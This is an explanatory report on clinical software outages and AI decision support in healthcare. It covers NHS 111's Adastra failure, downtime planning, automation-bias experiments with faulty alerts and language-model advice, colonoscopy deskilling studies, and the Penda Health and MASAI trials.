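Several providers reported that paper made each call longer. A modest increase in call length can overwhelm a busy call center. Suppose a center has 100 advisers and receives 540 calls an hour. At ten minutes per call, the advisers can handle 600 calls an hour. If paper lengthens the average call to 15 minutes, they can handle only 400, and the queue grows by 140 callers every hour.

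The national figures for August look surprisingly mild in comparison. Calls fell by 18% from July, to about 49,400 a day. The share of calls answered within a minute rose from 43% to 52%, but the average wait also rose, from 394 to 411 seconds, probably because some services got faster while others got slower. IC24's service in Mid and South Essex received 21% fewer calls than in July and said this had helped its performance, whereas HUC reported long delays.

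Calls may have fallen without a matching fall in the number of people who needed help. In Yorkshire, the data supplier thought a recorded message about technical difficulties might have reduced demand. The figures don't show whether anyone put off by the message went to a GP or an emergency department, or went without care.

The triage figures are much weaker evidence because many of the calls that advisers triaged on paper are missing from the data. NHS England urged caution about the figures for this reason. In August, 12.2% of triaged calls ended with advice to attend an emergency treatment center, up from 11.2% in July. Advisers working on paper might well be more cautious, but the rise could instead reflect which providers were able to report.

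### What is known about harm

The ICO found no evidence of actual harm to the people whose data Advanced handled, and neither it nor Advanced knew of any complaints from them. But the ICO was investigating data security rather than clinical care, and it noted reports of a significant effect on patients. A patient whose doctor called back three hours late would be unlikely to complain to a data-protection regulator, and might not know that the software had caused the delay.

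Other evidence is anecdotal. The news report carried by Patient Safety Learning quoted experts warning that patients might come to harm. An out-of-hours doctor who commented below Pulse's report preferred writing prescriptions by hand and recording notes in SystmOne to using Adastra, and knew of no reports of "anything bad happening". At Oxford Health, an NHS trust that lost both Adastra and its main patient record system, the chief executive told the board that staff had kept services going, but in a "sub-optimal manner" and often by working well beyond their contracted hours.

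A look-back review could have checked how many of the August callers later needed an ambulance, went into hospital or died, and compared them with similar callers in other weeks. It would have needed searchable copies of the paper records. Advanced worked with customers on a way to import records made during the outage, but the ICO does not report how complete the import was. London's 111 service updated its monthly figures after a full reconciliation. DHU, a large provider in the Midlands, still had no Adastra data for the whole of October, according to NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement October 2022* (2022). None of these accounts mentions a look-back review of callers.

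### How often downtime procedures fail

The Adastra outage was unusually long, but shorter outages are common enough to study. *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* (Davis) describes an analysis of three years of safety reports from a large US health system. The researchers searched 80,381 reports and found 76 that explicitly described a safety event during downtime, including planned downtime. They then read those 76 to see which clinical process had failed and whether staff had followed a downtime procedure.

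Laboratory orders and results accounted for 37 of the 76 events, and ordering or giving medicines accounted for 11. Many involved confusion about which patient a sample or result belonged to, or a failure to pass on information. In 35 of the reports (46%), staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow the one they had. In 21 (28%), they carried out the procedure successfully.

The sample leaves out most of the successes, because nobody files a safety report when staff follow a good procedure and nothing goes wrong. The 46% is therefore not the share of outages in which procedures fail. The 21 reports are still a useful warning, because in each one a safety event occurred even though staff had followed the procedure.

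A much wider outage began on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each one in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning US hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware, so they were able to measure the outage. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they looked for sudden drops in the number of addresses that responded and tested the connections through which hospital records exchange data with other software.

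They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). They recorded 128 failures of the data connections on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks. Where the address scans gave a recovery time, 58% of disruptions ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than two days.

The researchers then tried to identify what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, imaging and the portals staff use to view records. More than half were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

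The 34% figure does not show how many hospitals had to use paper, because a hospital's record system can keep working on the wards after its outside connection fails, and the scans could easily miss a failure behind a firewall or in a cloud service. The study covered only organizations that use Epic's software and did not measure patient outcomes.

### A downtime plan that staff can use

No single plan will suit every service. AMC PSO's *EHR Downtime* (2017), consensus guidelines for US academic hospitals, says institutions should accept, change or reject its recommendations depending on their resources and patients. The cases above still suggest what any plan needs to settle in advance.

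The first is the trigger. Staff need to know who can declare downtime and what counts as downtime. At BADGER, the duty team leader tells call handlers to switch to paper. At SECAmb, the manager on duty first checks whether one center or all of them have lost the dispatch software. The trigger should also cover partial failures. In August 2022, Practice Plus Group needed a fallback for referrals even though its Adastra system was running.

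Each task then needs someone assigned to it, and SECAmb keeps printed action cards for each role. One person, the "gate keeper", stands between the call handlers and the dispatchers and sends back any handler's card that lacks essentials such as the address or whether the patient is breathing. For a call in the most urgent category, the handler holds up a purple card, and a runner collects the details before the call ends.

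SECAmb also lists safety checks that stop working when the software fails. Its usual process for reviewing overdose and suicide calls depends on the dispatch system, so during an outage a senior clinician has to look for these calls among the waiting cases, ideally every 30 minutes. Other services could list their own alerts and assign someone to cover for each one during an outage.

Fallback tools have to work without the failed system. SECAmb keeps a laptop in each contact center with a live list of open calls, ready to print, and relies on the stand-alone version of Pathways for the triage questions. This setup would have worked well in the Adastra outage, but perhaps not in a fault like CrowdStrike's, which could also disable the laptops. A short printed list of emergency questions would be a sensible last resort.

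Services should stock enough paper forms for a long outage. ONC recommends an eight-hour supply, which would have covered most of the CrowdStrike disruptions. But Ellen Sun, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, cited a study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology outages lasted at least 12 hours (AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026)). SECAmb stocks at least 20,000 call cards, enough for about ten days. The first customers to regain Adastra had been without it for 18 days, so a plan also needs a way to reorder supplies and relieve tired staff.

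Calls can also be sent to other providers, and NHS England (2014) already had a national arrangement for sharing one area's calls among unaffected providers. This works best when only one provider fails, but Digital Health reported that 85% of 111 services worked with Adastra in August 2022. North Central London's provider estimated that 20% of its activity went to other providers, but shared routing also lengthened queues when every London service was busy.

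Drills show whether staff can carry out the plan. SECAmb gave existing staff eight hours of training on its paper process and plans a refresher every year. Sun recommends regular simulations and a debriefing after each real outage. She notes that radiologists who work after hours are more likely to experience an outage and have fewer colleagues to help, so some drills should take place at night. HSSIB found that training did not always cover system failure, which suggests that some English hospitals do not yet run such drills.

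Returning to the electronic system needs as much planning as switching to paper. At SECAmb, technical staff decide when to go back, and only trained people may enter the paper cards. They begin with patients who are still waiting for an ambulance, in order of urgency, and enter finished cases later. They write the new electronic reference number on each card, and data staff check the entries for mistakes. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* acknowledges that transcription errors may have occurred when staff copied backup records into the main system. The entries to check first are the allergies, current drugs and test results that later alerts will use.

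*Electronic patient record systems*, from the safety investigator HSSIB, describes an investigation into planned and unplanned losses of function that should add to the evidence on English hospitals. The launch date is January 2026, and the report is expected in spring 2027. The investigation will examine incidents in several settings, including how organizations prepared their staff, how they responded and what they changed afterwards.

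## Experiments on clinicians who receive wrong advice, no advice or lose the tool

The NHS 111 staff who lost Adastra knew they had to work without it. When a tool keeps running but gives wrong output, hospitals mostly rely on the clinician to notice. In experiments that test this, clinicians catch some of the errors, but they often perform worse with a faulty tool than with none.

### Missing and false alerts in simulated prescribing

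In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case came with a list of drugs to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal and five serious.

Every student did three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. In the faulty cases, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

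| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal, but when the alert for the dangerous drug did not appear, students missed far more errors than they did with no alerts at all.

In the cases without alerts, the researchers told students that nothing was checking their orders and advised them to use the drug reference. Those cases resemble an announced outage, while the cases with faulty alerts resemble a silent failure. The difference between 49% and 78% is a rough estimate of the harm a hospital could avoid by telling staff that an alert has stopped working. The estimate may be too high because each faulty case also contained a false alert, and some students may have dealt with that alert and assumed they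 had found the problem.

The students had little experience, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. No real patient was at risk. The software was wrong in half the cases where it was switched on, much more often than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Frequent errors give people more reason to check, and Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly accurate automation made people less likely to notice when it failed.

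Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference to how much students relied on the alerts. This is weak evidence that busy clinicians are equally safe, because the interrupted students could resume from the half-finished order still on their screen, and the longer cases were barely harder than the short ones.

### The combined error rate of doctor and software

These results can be used to estimate whether an imperfect tool does more good than harm. Suppose doctors write 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, the software warns about 900 of them, and the doctors respond as the students did.

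| Situation | Dangerous prescriptions | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software warns | 900 | 8.3% | 75 |
| Software gives no warning | 100 | 77.8% | 78 |
| Total with software | 1,000 | 15.3% | 153 |
| No software | 1,000 | 49.1% | 491 |

The students missed about three times as many errors as a hospital might have expected from multiplying the two miss rates. If the software misses 10% of errors and doctors miss 49%, the product is 4.9%, or 49 missed errors in 1,000. That estimate is too low because it assumes that doctors heed every correct alert and check just as carefully with the software as without it, and the students did neither.

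Even so, 153 errors are far fewer than 491. The software would have to miss about 59% of the dangerous prescriptions before the students did better without it.

Although the software makes prescribing safer on average, it can make it more dangerous for some patients. Suppose the 100 missing warnings all concern a new brand that nobody added to the rule, as with the carbamazepine reminder. For patients on that brand, 78 errors would get through, compared with 49 if the hospital had no alerts.

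If the software also gave false alerts on 200 safe prescriptions, the students would withhold about 129 of those drugs, compared with 15 without the alerts. Whether this offsets some of the benefit depends on what the patients needed the drugs for.

The estimate depends most on how often doctors override correct alerts. The students overrode 8% of them, but the doctors in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode nearly every allergy alert. If doctors in this example overrode 40% of the correct alerts, 360 errors would get through despite an alert. The total would be 438 errors, and most of the benefit would be lost.

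In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from a tool that reads lung tissue slides, and the tool was wrong in only 2.3% of them. With its help, they corrected 477 errors from their unassisted readings and changed 32 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Twelve of those 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the tool's error. Some diagnoses would probably have changed on a second reading without the tool, so it may not account for all 477 corrections, but the ratio of about 15 corrections to each new error is still very favorable.

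### Wrong advice about images

The best-known experiment on image readers is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

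| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion. Because the study compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, some of the gap reflects help from the correct suggestions. The 30% error rate in the second set was also artificial.

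Later work supports the finding about experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Among scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest that they are not.

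Advice can also change clinicians' confidence without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A doctor who becomes more confident for that reason may be less likely to seek a second opinion, although the study didn't test this.

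Many developers hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognize bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were images meant to highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model.

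Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and the explanations did not prevent the fall. The clinicians were assessing written cases in an online survey, whereas at the bedside they could have examined the patient or ordered another test. But the result seriously challenges the idea that clinicians are safe as long as they can see the basis for a recommendation, which is part of the US test for exempting software from regulation. A highlighted patch of lung shows where the model found its evidence, but not whether it drew the right conclusion.

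### Flawed advice from language models

In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors check a language model's written explanations, which should be easier to check than a highlighted image. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

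Reviewers who did not know the physicians' group assignments scored the answers. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. If the errors had no effect on the three cases where that group received sound advice, the loss on the other three must have been about twice the average. Around 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the flawed advice was not reducing its use.

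The trial was small and had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes as the wrong advice. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the answer.

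Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 that had been wrong and changed 23 from right to wrong. The average benefit is encouraging, but the citations had a troubling effect when CORA was mistaken:

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong physicians who adopted CORA's right answer | Right physicians who resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
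| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians seem to have used the citations sensibly, since CORA was right much more often when its sources supported its answer. But a source can appear to support a wrong answer, for example if it describes a similar disease, and in those cases most physicians who had been right abandoned their answer. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognize. The physician was initially right and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions.

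The same counts show that physicians lost more correct answers by distrusting CORA than by trusting it too much. They rejected its right answer in 61 cases in which they were wrong themselves, and accepted its wrong answer in 17 in which they had been right. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who used it.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues with a similar result. Clinicians diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. On written cases, then, the clinician can't be assumed to add safety. In real care, though, clinicians have information that the model lacks and written cases leave out, including how the patient looks and what has happened since someone last updated the record.

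### Colonoscopy on days without the tool

The fallback for almost any decision-support tool is a clinician working without it, so it matters whether using the tool makes clinicians worse at working alone. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, is well suited to studying this because AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination, and performance has an established measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

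Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial in which the software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on days it was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

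Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and attentive when it is off. They cite a laboratory study in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when AI was marking polyps.

If this is right, trials that alternate between days with and without the software could overstate its benefit, because using it has made doctors worse on the days without it. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software and 22.4% on days without it, but they had found them in 28.4% before they had the software.

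There are good reasons to doubt the explanation, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centers used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterward. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tighter schedules alone could have lowered detection. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead.

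After the software arrived, patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimated effect almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not fully adjust for why patients had come. The study also had no centers without AI for comparison. The detection rate fell most at the two centers where it had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates had been high partly by chance.

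Busier lists or different patients could explain the lower rate on "on" days at least as well as lost skill could, because either could affect every colonoscopy. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. In a reply to letters about the study, published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

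A Norwegian trial has since followed doctors through a period with the software and then a period after its removal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. The trial measured how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The Polish study used a different measure, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

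| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before its introduction.

This makes a lasting loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out an effect like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any additional growths that doctors missed there may have been mostly small ones, which the Norwegian study would not have counted.

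Pedersen and colleagues propose that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might then be temporary and disappear once doctors know that no help is coming. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is evidence against this explanation. A hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and followed performance for three years, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have hidden a small loss.

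None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who learn with the software from the start. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers, who had had the least practice without the software, often responded to every marking, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because they found it distracting.

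A much larger American study can't answer this question either. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at Veterans Health Administration sites that received the software and fell slightly at sites that did not. This is good evidence that the software helps while it is available, but an editorial published with the study warned that the software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

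### Remedies for over-reliance

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice makes them assess the case themselves, but it does not always stop them from giving up a right answer when the advice is wrong. Every physician in the CORA study decided first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted with a wrong one. The nurses in the English overdose case had also thought the dose was too high before a comment reassured them. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both did better than conventional resources. The summary in *AI Consilium* does not indicate that either order was safer.

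Deciding first also leaves a record. A hospital that stores both answers can count how often the tool corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them, as Chanda and colleagues did. But deciding first takes time and would be impractical for an alert that fires thousands of times a day.

There is better evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light for each piece of advice. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than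 the rest.

This is a promising result from a randomized trial, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped. Other models may readily notice an error that the researchers planted in good advice, but they could share the original model's blind spots and miss the errors it makes itself. A green light on a wrong answer might then make a doctor less careful than no light would.

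Explanations have had mixed results. The highlighted images did not protect clinicians from a biased model, and CORA's citations helped or harmed depending on whether its answer was right. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in radiology cases and found that written reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. A plausible reason is that a doctor can check each step of an argument and find the faulty one. This would work less well when the argument is fluent and the doctor doesn't know the subject.

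General training has not stopped wrong advice from misleading clinicians. All the physicians in the 2025 trial had taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without the course. By 2017, according to Lyell and colleagues, researchers had tried teaching people about automation bias, exposing them to automation failures and prompting them to verify the output, all with little success. Much of that research came from aviation and industrial control rather than medicine.

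Telling clinicians about a specific fault may work better than expecting constant suspicion, because they then need to take extra care with only a few patients. The VA's optional reminder in June 2023, for example, identified patients whose drug data might be wrong. No experiment described here tests such a warning directly. The closest evidence is from the medical students, who found more errors when they knew they had no alerts than when the alerts failed without notice.

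Van de Sande and colleagues recommend preserving unaided skill through scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. This is sensible but untested, and switching the AI off for real patients could mean more missed adenomas. At the American sites, detection rose by about five percentage points relative to the sites without the software. If a similar center turned the software off for 100 colonoscopies, adenomas might be missed in about five more patients. Practice on recorded or simulated examinations would avoid that risk, though it may not reproduce the inattention that the Polish researchers suspect.

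## Two trials in which AI support improved care: Nairobi clinics and Swedish breast screening

Two large deployments suggest that AI tools can help in ordinary care, which laboratory experiments can't show. In Nairobi, clinicians who had a language model review their notes recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, although a randomized trial did not find that more of their patients recovered. In southwest Sweden, software that assigns each mammogram to one or two radiologists helped them find more cancers with far fewer readings.

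### AI Consult's graded alerts

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then worked under supervision for one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its current assistant, AI Consult. The first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025 Penda switched to a version that runs in the background. When the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

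| Color | What the clinician sees | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: no concern | A check mark | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow: moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red: serious concern | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The error rates come from physicians who later rated a sample of visits, grouped here by the last color the model gave for the diagnosis or treatment. The colors were clearly related to errors in diagnosis and treatment, but the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of visits with a green check mark for treatment. The colors didn't help identify errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whichever color appeared.

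Penda added the check mark because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming. It also lets clinicians tell a check that found nothing from one that never ran, which they could not do with the Brigham's reminders.

Penda experimented with when to run the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also relaxed the instructions that set the alert threshold, because early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that few of Penda's clinicians would have had time to fill. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered red alerts.

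### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The final analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool, 49 without it and nearly 40,000 visits. For clinicians without the tool, the model still ran, but its responses were stored and not shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

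From March onward, the AI group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but about half of all treatment plans still contained errors.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end a typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who always checks a child's breathing but records it only when prompted would seem to have improved. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, although random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

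Patients' reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Satisfaction is also not a good guide to quality here, because patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere.

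Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the model's advice had not caused harm in any of them. Two of the patients in these reports died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The model had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

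The study's sponsors had an interest in a good result. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or for Penda, which built the tool. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits bias, but an independent trial was still needed.

### What coaching may have added

Penda's main measure of adoption was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on at least one part of the record was still red. In the first weeks the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts did little better than those who could not.

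Part of the explanation was technical. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that responses were arriving too late to be useful, because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. The problem had not appeared in testing before the launch. Engineers got the average response time below three seconds.

Penda also had a respected colleague at each clinic show others how to use the tool, and managers explained why it mattered. Clinicians saw their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so coaches asked them to write during the visit.

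The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% after coaching began. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that coaching helped, and it probably did. But Penda had also sped up the software and revised the model's instructions during the first month, and it coached the whole AI group, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first and then got worse again.

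Ranking clinicians by how often they agree with the model is also risky, because it rewards agreement even when the model is wrong. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so the pressure to agree was reasonable in this case. A clinic that used the same ranking with a worse model would train its staff to make commission errors.

### The randomized trial of 2025

The independent test began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

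The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with the busiest contributing 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls. Even so, the result is not good evidence of a benefit, because it changed direction with adjustment.

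Even a small benefit could matter across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Over a year, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice.

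The trial confirmed the improvement in recorded care. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. Several things could explain why this did not lead to clearly better outcomes. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Some control clinicians may have learned from AI Consult in the earlier study, which would narrow the difference. And 14 days is too short for some benefits to appear. For example, a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026), but a child sent home with such a defect might seem well two weeks later.

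The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe. If 40% of Penda's visits in a year produced a red alert, about 6,400 visits would include unsafe advice that the clinician ought to reject. Ignoring good advice was a more common problem. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their choice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. In at least 289 of those 716, the clinician must have followed part of the advice.

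Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now outdated. OpenAI reports that scores on its health benchmark doubled between GPT-4o and o3, which is also outdated. A current model would probably give better advice, but that would not help much if clinicians ignored the advice or it came too slowly. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed.

### One radiologist or two

European breast-screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which catches more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of scarce staff time. The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

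After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, the software Transpara gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read images scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the images once before turning the marks on.

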